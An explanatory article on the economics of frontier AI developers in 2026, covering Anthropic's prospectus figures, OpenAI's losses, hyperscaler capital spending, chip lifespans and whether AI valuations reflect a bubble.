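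Some market data suggest that buyers pay a large premium for quality. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports figures from Vercel, a platform that routes software developers' requests to different AI models. In August 2026, openly downloadable models handled more than half of the text on the platform, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. But no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, and open models trail by about four months on average. A developer with the best model can therefore charge a high price for only a few months before it needs a better one. That is a reason to keep spending, but it also makes the lasting monopoly profits in Kuhle's account less likely.

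### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic describes its position similarly. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, it wrote in a draft of its prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Some of that revenue came from customers moving from an old Claude model to a new one, which they would also have done if releases were slower. Even so, a developer that skipped a generation would within months be selling a product that most of its customers had already left.

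Anthropic also concedes, as TechCentral.ie reports, that rivals with fewer safety rules may improve their models faster than it does. This warning is partly a legal formality, because a prospectus has to list whatever could go wrong, so Anthropic's behaviour is better evidence. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Two months later the company was raising tens of billions of dollars to finance further development. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the filing in his newsletter thezvi, concludes that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. A contestant in Kuhle's tournament would behave the same way, since the firms gain from restraint only if they all show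 it.

Mowshowitz also reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, with the company warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. If this works, part of the return on a larger model comes from faster research, the effect missing from Hao and Merrill's equations. Falling behind also becomes more damaging, because the leader's advantage could widen.

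Anthropic also tells investors that it expects demand for advanced AI to be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on the draft prospectus. If so, a developer that buys too little capacity loses sales as well as falling behind its competitors. Anthropic's recent results support this view. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which the company links to capacity it had bought well in advance.

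### Paying early to find out

One argument for heavy spending on training does not depend on what rivals do. A training run gives the developer a model and information about whether the next increase in scale is likely to work and whether customers want the result. The developer also gains the staff, software and data centers needed for that increase. It can then decide whether to continue or stop, an ability economists call a real option.

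A training budget that exceeds what the model will earn can still be reasonable if the developer learns from the run whether a larger one would be profitable. Suppose a $3 billion run will earn back only $2 billion, but will show whether a $10 billion successor would earn $20 billion, which has a one-in-four chance, or nothing. If the developer funds the successor only after a good result, it expects to lose $1 billion on the first run and gain $2.5 billion (a quarter of $10 billion) on the second, for a net gain of $1.5 billion. Funding the $10 billion run without the test would lose $5 billion on average.

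The argument holds only as long as the developer can still stop. Anthropic can cancel most of its agreements with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, with 90 days' notice. But about 80% of the $518 billion in the draft prospectus was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. A company that has signed for ten years of capacity has given up much of the freedom to stop that makes early spending valuable.

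In 2025, Meta decided to spend $100 billion or $200 billion on AI infrastructure without knowing whether the investment would succeed. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed the decision on John Collison's podcast *Cheeky Pint*, in an episode posted on October 12, 2026. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work* reports that he had asked Alexandr Wang, the company's AI chief, whether he was sure it would work. Wang said on the podcast that this was "not clear at all" and that he could offer little more than a "vibe report" on his team's progress. Susan Li, the finance chief, warned more than once that failure would be enormously expensive. According to JawaPos' *Usai Bertahun-tahun Ikuti Aturan Apple, Zuckerberg Siapkan Rp 3.604 Triliun* (2026), an Indonesian article relaying Fortune's coverage, Wang called the approach the reverse of a start-up's,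 which tests an idea in stages before putting in more money.

Zuckerberg had given his reason a year before the podcast, in remarks Fortune (2025) reported that September. He thought "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, became possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, the company would be "out of position" on what he expected to be the most important technology in history.

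Because the argument rests on unequal losses, it can justify a bet that will probably fail. If the technology has a one-in-five chance of arriving early, and building early wastes $200 billion when it does not, the bet is worth making only if being late would cost Meta more than $800 billion. At even odds, being late would have to cost more than $200 billion. Zuckerberg gave no figure for the odds or the loss, and someone who assumes a large enough loss can defend almost any budget this way.

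Meta released a new model, Muse Wonder, on the day the podcast appeared, and its executives described it as level with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shareholders had been more skeptical the previous quarter, when Meta reported its lowest free cash flow in years and its shares fell 8%.

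## What the spending earns

When Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, it became the first independent frontier developer to publish detailed accounts. It earned $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Much of the increase came from existing business customers, who by the end of September were paying about nine times as much as a year before, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year had risen from about 950 to 11,900.

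This income could also shrink quickly. Many customers pay by use, and the five largest supplied 21% of third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO. The newsletter points out that these customers can cut their spending much faster than Anthropic can cut its compute bill.

### Profit on each sale, loss overall

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying a product. A company with a good margin can still lose money if it spends more on expansion than it makes on sales. Understanding AI contrasts Amazon in its early years with MoviePass, a cinema subscription service. Amazon might have paid $7 or $8 for a CD that it sold for $9.95, while a typical MoviePass customer paid $9.95 and used tickets worth more than that. Amazon could therefore become profitable by growing, while each new MoviePass customer added to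 the company's losses.

In early 2025, Anthropic was close to MoviePass's position, keeping 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. A year later it kept 85 cents, but it still made an operating loss because it spent more than half its revenue on research and development, mostly for models it had yet to sell.

| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
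| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Serving paying customers | 2.4 |
| Partner fees, sales and marketing | 3.2 |
| Research and development | about 9.7 |
| Other expenses | about 1.7 |
| **Operating loss** | **0.7** |

OnlyCFO calculates that Anthropic's gross margin would be about 55.5% if half of research and development counted as a cost of supply, and about 26% if all of it did. A traditional software company can sell a product for years after writing it, so it has good reason to leave development out of its gross margin. Anthropic has to keep paying for research just to maintain its present sales, so its 85% gross margin is not comparable with that of an ordinary software company.

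Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic had free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) of about $3.45 billion in the half-year, despite its operating loss. It rents most of its hardware, so it spent only $482 million on capital projects. It also paid staff $2.2 billion in shares, an expense that uses no cash.

The much larger net loss of $80.7 billion is even less useful for judging the business. About $72 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar instruments, which become more valuable as Anthropic does. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for the company, so a higher valuation makes its reported loss larger.

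### One pool of chips

Anthropic's gross margin depends on how it divides the cost of its shared chips among their uses, and it does not disclose the rule. If a chip answers customers' requests during the day and runs experiments at night, the company has to decide which activity to charge for the hours in between and for spare capacity kept ready for a surge in demand.

If $1 billion of the compute that Anthropic assigned to research actually went to serving customers, the gross margin would fall from 85% to 79%, but the operating loss would stay the same. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million. Counting all of that as a cost of serving customers would lower the margin from 85% to 81%.

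The shortage of compute may also have raised the margin. Tom's Hardware suggests that the shortage, along with better efficiency, held down the cost of serving customers. Anthropic warns that margins may narrow when new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

Revenue per dollar of total compute can be calculated without dividing the compute pool among its uses. Anthropic's figure rose fivefold in little more than a year, then fell in the third quarter of 2026. The first-quarter figures in the table below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. "Adjusted" results leave out pay in shares and some other items.

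| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per compute dollar | Operating result | Adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion | +$2.2 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.71 | −$0.6 billion | +$2.5 billion |

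Anthropic needed about $1.97 of revenue per dollar of compute to break even in the first half, because its other expenses came to 49% of revenue. It took in $1.82 over the half as a whole and passed the break-even level only in the second quarter.

Timing explains much of the second-quarter jump. Anthropic orders most of its capacity far ahead, so its compute bill doesn't change with demand. Revenue rose by $6.9 billion between the first and second quarters, while compute costs rose by only $2.2 billion. A high ratio can therefore mean that the company uses its chips well or that it ordered too few. The ratio can also rise because the company moved chips from research to paying customers, which leaves less compute for developing the next model.

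Anthropic ran short of computing capacity in the third quarter and bought $5 billion of it on short-term contracts, at significantly higher prices than under its long-term agreements. These purchases equaled about half of its compute bill for the quarter. Ordering too much capacity would also lower the ratio, because the company would pay for idle chips. Overordering is the larger danger for a company with about $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments.

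### Three results for one quarter

News reports variously gave Anthropic's third-quarter result as an adjusted profit margin of 11%, an adjusted margin of 15% and a loss of $567 million. The loss is the operating result under standard accounting rules, as reported in the amended prospectus Anthropic filed on November 2. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to short-term compute and also to a $2 billion noncash charge for a donation-matching program.

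The adjusted profit in the same filing is $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. The donation charge would explain about two-thirds of the $3 billion gap between the two results, and share-based pay would explain much of the rest.

The 11% is an earlier figure for the adjusted margin. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* reports that Anthropic gave prospective investors a figure of "over 11%" in mid-October. The filing is the better source, though it is unclear why the figure rose by about four points before then.

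Adding back only the donation charge gives a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. This is probably the fairest summary of the quarter, since pay in shares is a real cost to shareholders and a matched donation has little to do with selling AI. But this is only one quarter, and Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute soon. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), thinks the company may make a profit for another quarter or two and then return to losses.

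### OpenAI in the same quarter

OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from documents it showed to investors. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion. The loss excludes pay in shares, which was another $2.6 billion according to Kommersant's *WSJ*, so the comparable figure for Anthropic is its adjusted profit of $2.5 billion, not its $567 million loss.

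OpenAI's adjusted margin improved from −150% to −109% over the quarter even though its loss grew by $0.8 billion. Revenue rose by about half, from roughly $6.7 billion, while costs rose by about a quarter, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. The loss grew because costs started from a much higher base and so rose by more dollars. If both had kept growing at those rates, revenue would have caught up with costs in about four more quarters. But Hindustan Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November was roughly the same as two months earlier.

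The two companies also count revenue differently. When a cloud company sells Claude, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's fee as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Anthropic's partner fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half, about 17% of its revenue. Deducting 17% from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue leaves about $14 billion, still well above OpenAI's.

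Free users account for part of the difference in profit. Only about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of those who use it each week, and OpenAI pays for the compute that serves the others. In 2025 it spent around $4.5 billion serving paying users and around $4 billion serving everyone else, according to figures from The Information cited in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). OpenAI's gross margin for the year was 33%, but it would be about 66% if only the cost of serving paying users were counted. Free users may yet bring in money by subscribing or through the advertising that OpenAI introduced in 2026.

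### Each model as its own business

Dario Amodei argued on the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025 that annual accounts make Anthropic's business look worse than it is. In his example, quoted by the blogger Philipp Dubach, a model that costs $100 million to train in 2023 brings in $200 million in 2024. But the company spends $1 billion in 2024 on training the next model, and $10 billion the year after. Its reported losses grow each year, even though each model brings in twice what it cost to train.

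The same thing happens when costs only triple. Suppose the first model costs $1 billion to train, the second $3 billion and the third $9 billion. Each goes on sale the year after it is trained and earns twice its training cost, after the expense of serving customers.

| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | | | −1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 | | −1 |
| 3 | | +6 | −9 | −3 |
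| 4 | | | +18 | +18 if it trains nothing new |
| **Total** | **+1** | **+3** | **+9** | **+13** |

Every model makes money, yet the company loses more in the third year than in the first two together. In the fourth year it earns $18 billion if it stops training. If it trains another model for $27 billion, it loses $9 billion instead.

The company's result in any year after the first is

result = C × (m − g)

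where C is what it cost to train the model now on sale, m is what that model earns per dollar of training, and g is the factor by which training costs grow each year. A model repays its training when m is above 1, but the company makes money only when m is above g. In the example m is 2 and g is 3, so the company would start to make a profit as soon as its costs less than doubled each year.

*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* reaches a similar conclusion by counting compute. With a gross margin of 50%, a developer that uses half its chips to serve customers earns enough to pay for the other half, which it can use for research. This works as long as its total compute stays the same. But suppose it will need three times as much compute next year, half of it for serving. If it wants to use as much compute for research now as it will use for serving then, research alone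 would take 1.5 times all the compute it has today. The losses come from growth, and on this view they would end when growth stopped.

Both arguments assume that the developer could slow down and keep its customers. With rivals only months behind, its surplus would soon disappear, so m depends on how long a model stays competitive.

### Short lives and falling prices

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model from August to December 2025. OpenAI does not publish figures for single models, so they counted all its sales in those four months, about $6 billion. Serving customers cost about $4 billion, which left $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At $2 billion every four months, recovering that spending would have taken ten months. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 after four months, and Google's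 Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

Whether a model pays for itself depends on which costs are counted. If only training is counted, as in Amodei's example, GPT-5 almost certainly paid for itself, because $2 billion is more than the highest estimate for GPT-4.5's final run, which probably took more compute than GPT-5's. Sevilla and colleagues count all research over four months, including failed experiments and work that will help later models. This is a strict test of GPT-5 alone, but the total is closer to what a company has to pay to stay in business.

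Anthropic's 2026 results further support the argument. Its models less than six months old brought in about $13.6 billion in the third quarter. At the 85% gross margin it reported to investors, their gross profit was about $11.5 billion, more than the $9.7 billion Anthropic spent on research and development in the first half. Deducting partner fees and marketing at the first-half rate leaves $8.8 billion, slightly less than the research and development spending. The comparison is rough, because models released in April drew on research from before January, and those released in September drew on research done after June. Even so, Anthropic's models were earning back their costs in around a quarter, while OpenAI's had not done so in four months.

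Falling prices can quickly erode the profit a model earns. Suppose a model's gross profit in its first month equals a sixth of its training cost. If it keeps earning at that rate, it covers its training cost in six months and earns twice that cost in a year. If the monthly profit shrinks by 10% each month, covering the cost takes nearly nine months, and the model earns only 1.2 times the cost in a year. If the profit shrinks by 20% a month, the model never covers its training cost.

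Market prices have fallen faster than that by one measure. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls 50-fold in a typical year, or about 28% a month. The estimate compares the cheapest models able to do the same task, so a developer selling the best model does not have to cut its own price as fast. Its serving costs also fall. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 while preserving its margins. But the same percentage margin on a lower price yields less gross profit per task, so customers would have to run about two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same total.

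Usage has so far grown faster than prices have fallen, but by a smaller margin than before. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi, thinks customers disliked several versions of Opus while OpenAI's competing model impressed them, and he expects growth to pick up again. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude's coding tools is nearing saturation. OpenAI has cut prices to win business customers. In October it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two other models in its range, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

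Some customers may be shortening the commercial life of the models they pay for. Anthropic disclosed that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from companies that broke its usage rules. OnlyCFO reads this as mostly distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Sales for distillation earn Anthropic money but also help its competitors catch up.

A developer earns nothing from outside customers on a model it withholds as unsafe. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than those they sold, and that many of their employees doubted that the strongest could be safely released. If the developer in the example above had to withhold Model C, its three models together would lose $5 billion instead of making $13 billion. The developer could recover some of the cost by using the model itself, such as to write code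 or speed up research, but that would bring in money only through later products. If its rivals also withheld their strongest models, the models already on sale would face less competition and could earn for longer.

### Revenue at the cloud companies

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, 329% more than a year earlier, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the main suppliers.

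These three companies also profit from selling Claude, so they can earn from both a Claude subscription and the chips that run it. Sales through them came to about $7.8 billion in the first half, and the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from these sales has more than quadrupled since 2023. If cloud companies received most of the $2.7 billion increase in partner fees, they kept about a third of what customers paid through them.

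Rising cloud revenue is good evidence of demand for AI only when the company renting the chips pays from its own sales. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI thus paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers, and investors' capital covered the difference. Microsoft counts that money as revenue, just as it would a payment from a bank or a retailer.

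Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so its revenue could have covered the whole compute bill. Its payments to cloud companies now come mostly from AI sales, while OpenAI's still depend heavily on investors' willingness to fund losses.

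## How investors price returns that have not arrived

The four largest hyperscalers expect to spend about $730 billion on capital projects in 2026. That spending makes sense only if the equipment earns enough to cover its capital charge, which is calculated with the same formula as the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data center.

Suppose two thirds of the money, $487 billion, buys servers and networking that last five years, and the other $243 billion buys buildings and power equipment that last twenty. To recover the investment and earn a 10% return, the owner needs $128 billion a year for the first group and $29 billion for the second, or $157 billion in all. If 60 cents of each dollar of revenue remains after electricity, repairs and staff, the owner needs about $262 billion a year in revenue.

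The two-thirds split follows *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), which estimates that a 200-megawatt AI training campus costs about $8.2 billion, roughly two thirds of it for computing equipment. The other assumptions are less certain. The required revenue would rise to $314 billion if only 50 cents of each dollar remained, or to $307 billion at a 15% return. The $730 billion also includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so the AI part needs less revenue.

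Equipment owners have to receive the $262 billion, and end customers may have to pay more. If developers rented all the new capacity and spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, they would need about $451 billion from their own customers. Meta uses most of its capacity itself, so much of its return comes as extra advertising sales that no count of AI revenue includes.

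### How long a chip keeps earning

The life of the servers changes the result more than the required return does.

| Life of servers and networking | Capital charge per year | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | $140 billion | $234 billion |
| Five years | $157 billion | $262 billion |
| Three years | $224 billion | $374 billion |

For a single year of spending, moving from five years to three adds $112 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic and OpenAI together take in at their third-quarter pace.

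Google assumes its chips will last six years, but the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz writes that most hyperscalers assume five. He adds that Nvidia's goal of a new chip design every twelve months could shorten that lifespan. On $431 billion of spending, he estimates that the industry would need $180 billion of revenue a year if chips last five years and $276 billion if they last three.

The assumed life of servers also affects reported profit. $487 billion of servers costs $97 billion a year if spread over five years and $162 billion a year if spread over three. A company that assumes too long a life reports too much profit now and takes a loss later, when it retires the equipment early. Free cash flow avoids this problem because it counts the whole price when the equipment is bought.

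The capital-charge formula also assumes that a chip earns the same amount every year. If its income falls, a chip can run for five years and still be a poor investment. Performance per dollar has been rising 49% a year, and if rental prices fell in step, an existing chip's income would shrink by about a third each year. To return 10% a year over five years, the chip would have to earn 47% of its price in the first year, compared with 26% if its income stayed level. A chip that lasted only three years but had level income would need to earn 40% a year.

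Chip rental prices, however, rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Owners of old chips do well in a shortage because customers who cannot get new ones will pay for whatever is available. The increase supports the longer lifetimes for now, but it is weak evidence about 2030, when the chips bought this year will be four years old and much more capacity may be running.

The lifespan of chips matters more as short-lived equipment takes up a larger share of spending. According to the Taiwanese outlet udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！* (2026), about 75% of Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter went to short-lived equipment such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier. If all four companies did the same, the revenue needed would be $276 billion with five-year chips and $403 billion with three-year chips. The shift also gives Microsoft some flexibility, because it can stop replacing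 chips much sooner than it can recover the cost of a building.

### Why the published estimates disagree

Estimates of the revenue AI needs run from under $200 billion to $6 trillion, largely because they measure different things. The venture investor David Cahn (2026), in *AI’s $1.5T Question*, estimates the revenue that equipment bought in one year must bring in over its lifetime. He takes Nvidia's projected data-center sales at an annual rate, doubles them to include buildings and other equipment, and doubles the result again, assuming that half of revenue goes to other costs and profits.

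Cahn's figure was $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024, $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026. Each figure is a total, not a yearly requirement. Five years of revenue at $262 billion a year, as calculated above, comes to $1.3 trillion. That roughly agrees with his latest estimate, although his includes no explicit charge for the time investors wait.

Other estimates give the annual revenue needed to support many years of construction combined. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032 and to invest about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US* reports his conclusion that the industry would need about $3.7 trillion of revenue a year by 2032. Reaching that level from OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of roughly $100 billion would require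 growth of about 80% a year.

In the $730 billion example, each dollar of spending requires about 36 cents of revenue a year. The same ratio applied to $10.3 trillion also gives $3.7 trillion. The match is partly luck, because servers bought in 2025 would have worn out by 2032 and some of the money pays for sites that will open later. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) describes another Columbia Business School model, which gives a similar figure from nearly $9 trillion of investment.

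The consulting firm Bain has the highest estimate of the revenue AI needs to earn, at $6 trillion a year by 2031. Rai's *Global AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion to justify data centres* reports that Bain expects existing kinds of AI service to supply up to $1.8 trillion of this, leaving $4.2 trillion to come from new products such as robots and drug discovery. ITPro's *Here's how AI could pay for itself* explains that cloud companies' capital spending is usually about a quarter of industry revenue. Spending of $1.5 trillion in 2031 would therefore require $6 trillion of revenue.

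This ratio describes a business with its usual costs and profits, so it overstates what the industry needs to break even. Bain also forecasts $5–6.5 trillion of data-center spending by 2030. At 36 cents per dollar, the industry would need $1.8–2.3 trillion in annual revenue to break even, and existing services could nearly cover that under Bain's most optimistic forecast. Most of the missing $4.2 trillion therefore results from the choice of method. The break-even figure would be higher if chips lasted only three years or if many were idle.

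Older estimates are smaller because companies planned to build less at the time. *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, by anomalyinvestments, cites J.P. Morgan's figure of $650 billion a year for a 10% return and an earlier Bain projection that $2 trillion would be required by 2030. Bain's newer requirement, for 2031, is three times as large.

### What a share price assumes

Investors in a developer's shares also pay now for money that may come later. The standard way to value such money is discounted cash flow, which reduces each future amount by the return an investor could have earned while waiting:

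value = FCF₁ ÷ (1 + r) + FCF₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + … + FCF_T ÷ (1 + r)^T + TV ÷ (1 + r)^T

FCF is free cash flow in each year, r is the required return and TV is the terminal value, or what the company will be worth in year T. At a required return of 10%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 today.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the growth that would justify a price. Late in 2026 investors valued Anthropic at around $1.75 trillion and OpenAI at around $1.25 trillion. Suppose neither company pays shareholders anything for ten years and each is then worth 20 times its free cash flow, the multiple that a 10% return and 5% lasting growth would justify. Suppose also that a quarter of revenue becomes free cash flow, which neither company is close to sustaining today.

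| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Price now | $1.75 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Value needed in ten years | $4.5 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Free cash flow needed then | $227 billion | $162 billion |
| Revenue needed then | $908 billion | $648 billion |
| Revenue now (third quarter × 4) | $68 billion | $40 billion |
| Growth needed per year | 30% | 32% |

OpenAI needs slightly faster growth despite its lower price, because it starts from less revenue. It also has to fund large losses. If it issues new shares until today's holders own 80% of the company, the growth they need rises to about 35% a year. If either company turned 15% of revenue into free cash flow instead of 25%, the required growth would rise to 36–39%.

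Growth of 30% a year is slow by Anthropic's recent standards, since its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, but sustaining it for ten years would be much harder. Anthropic would end with nearly twice the present revenue of Alphabet, which took in $127.6 billion in the same quarter. Together the two developers would need almost $1.6 trillion a year. PIMCO's *The Economics of AI Scale* calculates that 4.9 billion people paying $20 a month would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year. Most of the money would therefore have to come from businesses, perhaps from AI agents doing work that companies now pay people to do.

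Wachter and Wachter (2026) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, asking how large a productivity boom companies must expect for their AI spending to make sense. Their scenarios add 5 to 58 percentage points to cumulative US output growth by 2030, with long-term growth averaging about 7% a year and AI making up 8–39% of the economy. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, the input is capital spending by five hyperscalers, which rises from $380 billion in 2025 to $1.09 trillion in 2027.

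The result shows what would make the spending rational, but it is weak evidence that such a boom is coming. A company that spends for fear of falling behind, a motive Meta's chief executive has described, may invest as much while expecting much less growth.

### Cash, options and resale

A high price can reflect the cash investors expect, the value of possibilities a single forecast leaves out, or their hope of selling to someone else for more.

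Uncertainty about growth can greatly raise a company's expected value. A company certain to grow 30% a year for ten years will end up about 14 times its present size. If its growth is instead equally likely to be 10% or 50% a year, the average rate is still 30%, but the company ends up either 2.6 or 58 times as large, and the average of the two is 30. Uncertainty has more than doubled the expected size, because the good case gains far more than the bad case loses. The effect is larger if a developer can expand after good news and stop after bad. An investor who pays a fair price for shares in such a company can still lose money half the time.

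Lenders can gain no more than their interest, so they have less reason than shareholders to pay for uncertainty. This partly explains why *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, found that debt was priced more cautiously than shares.

The hope of resale is what economists mean by a bubble. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a review of whether AI is in one, write the price as

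P = F + B

where F is the value of expected cash flows, including those from growth options, and B is an extra amount that buyers pay only because they expect later buyers to pay it too. For the bubble to last, B has to grow at the return investors require. If it might burst, it has to grow faster still while it survives. With a required return of 10% and a one-in-five chance of collapse each year, B must rise 37.5% in every year that it does not collapse (1.10 ÷ 0.80 = 1.375).

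Prices can also surge and then collapse without a bubble of this kind. Wang and Chen draw on a 2009 model by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, in which investors gradually learn how productive a new technology is. At first, its failure would hurt only the few companies that use it, so shareholders can spread the risk over many investments and accept a modest return. Good news about the technology then pushes up the share prices of the companies that make it.

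As the technology spreads, its success or failure starts to affect the whole economy. Owning shares in many companies no longer protects investors from that risk, so they demand a higher return and share prices fall, even if the technology works. For a company with steady growth, the share price equals next year's expected cash per share divided by (r − g), where r is the return investors demand and g is the growth rate. If the expected cash is $5, r is 10% and g is 5%, the price is $100. If r rises to 12% and nothing else changes, the price falls to about $71.

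Wachter and Wachter's scenarios contain a similar effect. An AI boom raises the return that investors require from shares by about 3.5 percentage points, 3 of them as compensation for risk. Without faster growth, that would cut the price in the example to $59. If growth also rose by 3.5 points, the price would not change. Even a successful AI boom could therefore lower the share prices of companies whose profits did not keep up.

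### The case for and against a bubble

The evidence against a bubble is strongest for the companies that sell equipment. Nvidia's data-center business took in $75.2 billion in one quarter, as Wang and Chen note, and has high margins and identifiable customers. Controlled studies have also found that AI makes writers and customer-support staff more productive. But these gains do not necessarily become profits for AI companies, because competition may pass most of the benefit to customers.

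Wang and Chen note that capital spending has outrun revenue in some parts of the industry, and that private valuations are concentrated in a few developers with complicated supplier deals. They compare data centers to the fiber-optic networks that telephone companies laid in the 1990s. The internet eventually used the fiber, but many of the companies had borrowed too much and built too early, which shows that investors can lose money on a technology that succeeds.

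A 2019 study by Robin Greenwood and colleagues examined industries whose share prices had risen sharply. Those industries did not earn lower returns on average afterwards, but they were more likely to crash. A sharp rise in prices therefore does not mean that a crash is certain.

No statistical test settles the dispute. Some tests detect accelerating price growth, but a company's revenue growth can accelerate too. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold in a year. Analysts can instead compare prices with estimated value, but the estimate depends on their assumptions. In the ten-year example, Anthropic is worth $1.75 trillion if it turns 25% of revenue into free cash flow and $1.05 trillion if it turns 15%. A market price of $1.75 trillion would therefore be fair at the higher margin and 67% too high at the lower one, and nobody will know the actual margin for years.

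Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts, most likely among private developers, applications with thin profit margins and speculative data centers. The distinction is useful, but the parts are financially connected. OpenAI spends investors' money on cloud services, and the cloud companies spend much of their income on chips. If developers are overpriced, some of the solid revenue of cloud and chip companies depends on that overpricing.

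### How shares reacted in October 2026

Quarterly results show more often how investors see the spending. In its summary of the October results, LaC News24 (2026), an Italian regional outlet, described a market that separated companies able to fund their own growth from those with negative free cash flow. At first sight, the prices fit this account.

| | Meta | Alphabet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
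| Results published | October 21 | October 28 | October 28 |
| Shares that evening | Up as much as 4%, then nearly flat | Down more than 10% | Up more than 4% |
| Close the next day | Down 7% | Down 12.6% | Down 0.2% |
| Free cash flow in the quarter | Negative | −$9.1 billion | +$18.6 billion |

Meta's brief gain came only in after-hours trading. Freedom Bunker (2026), which reposts a market blog, says the gain disappeared after the finance chief, Susan Li, said that expanding the company's Muse assistant would require significant investment. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the shares fell 7% in the next full session. Meta had also raised the bottom of its range for 2026 capital spending by $5 billion, declined to give a figure for 2027 and created a class of non-voting shares. Investors may have worried about the spending, the prospect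 of new shares or both.

Alphabet's shares had their worst day since they began trading more than 20 years ago, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). The fall is a poor example of investors punishing an increase in spending, because Alphabet's capital spending for the quarter was $3.7 billion below analysts' expectations. The company also kept its forecast for the year, though it repeated that spending would rise significantly in 2027. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that analysts had expected free cash flow near zero and that advertising revenue was $1.4 billion below forecasts.

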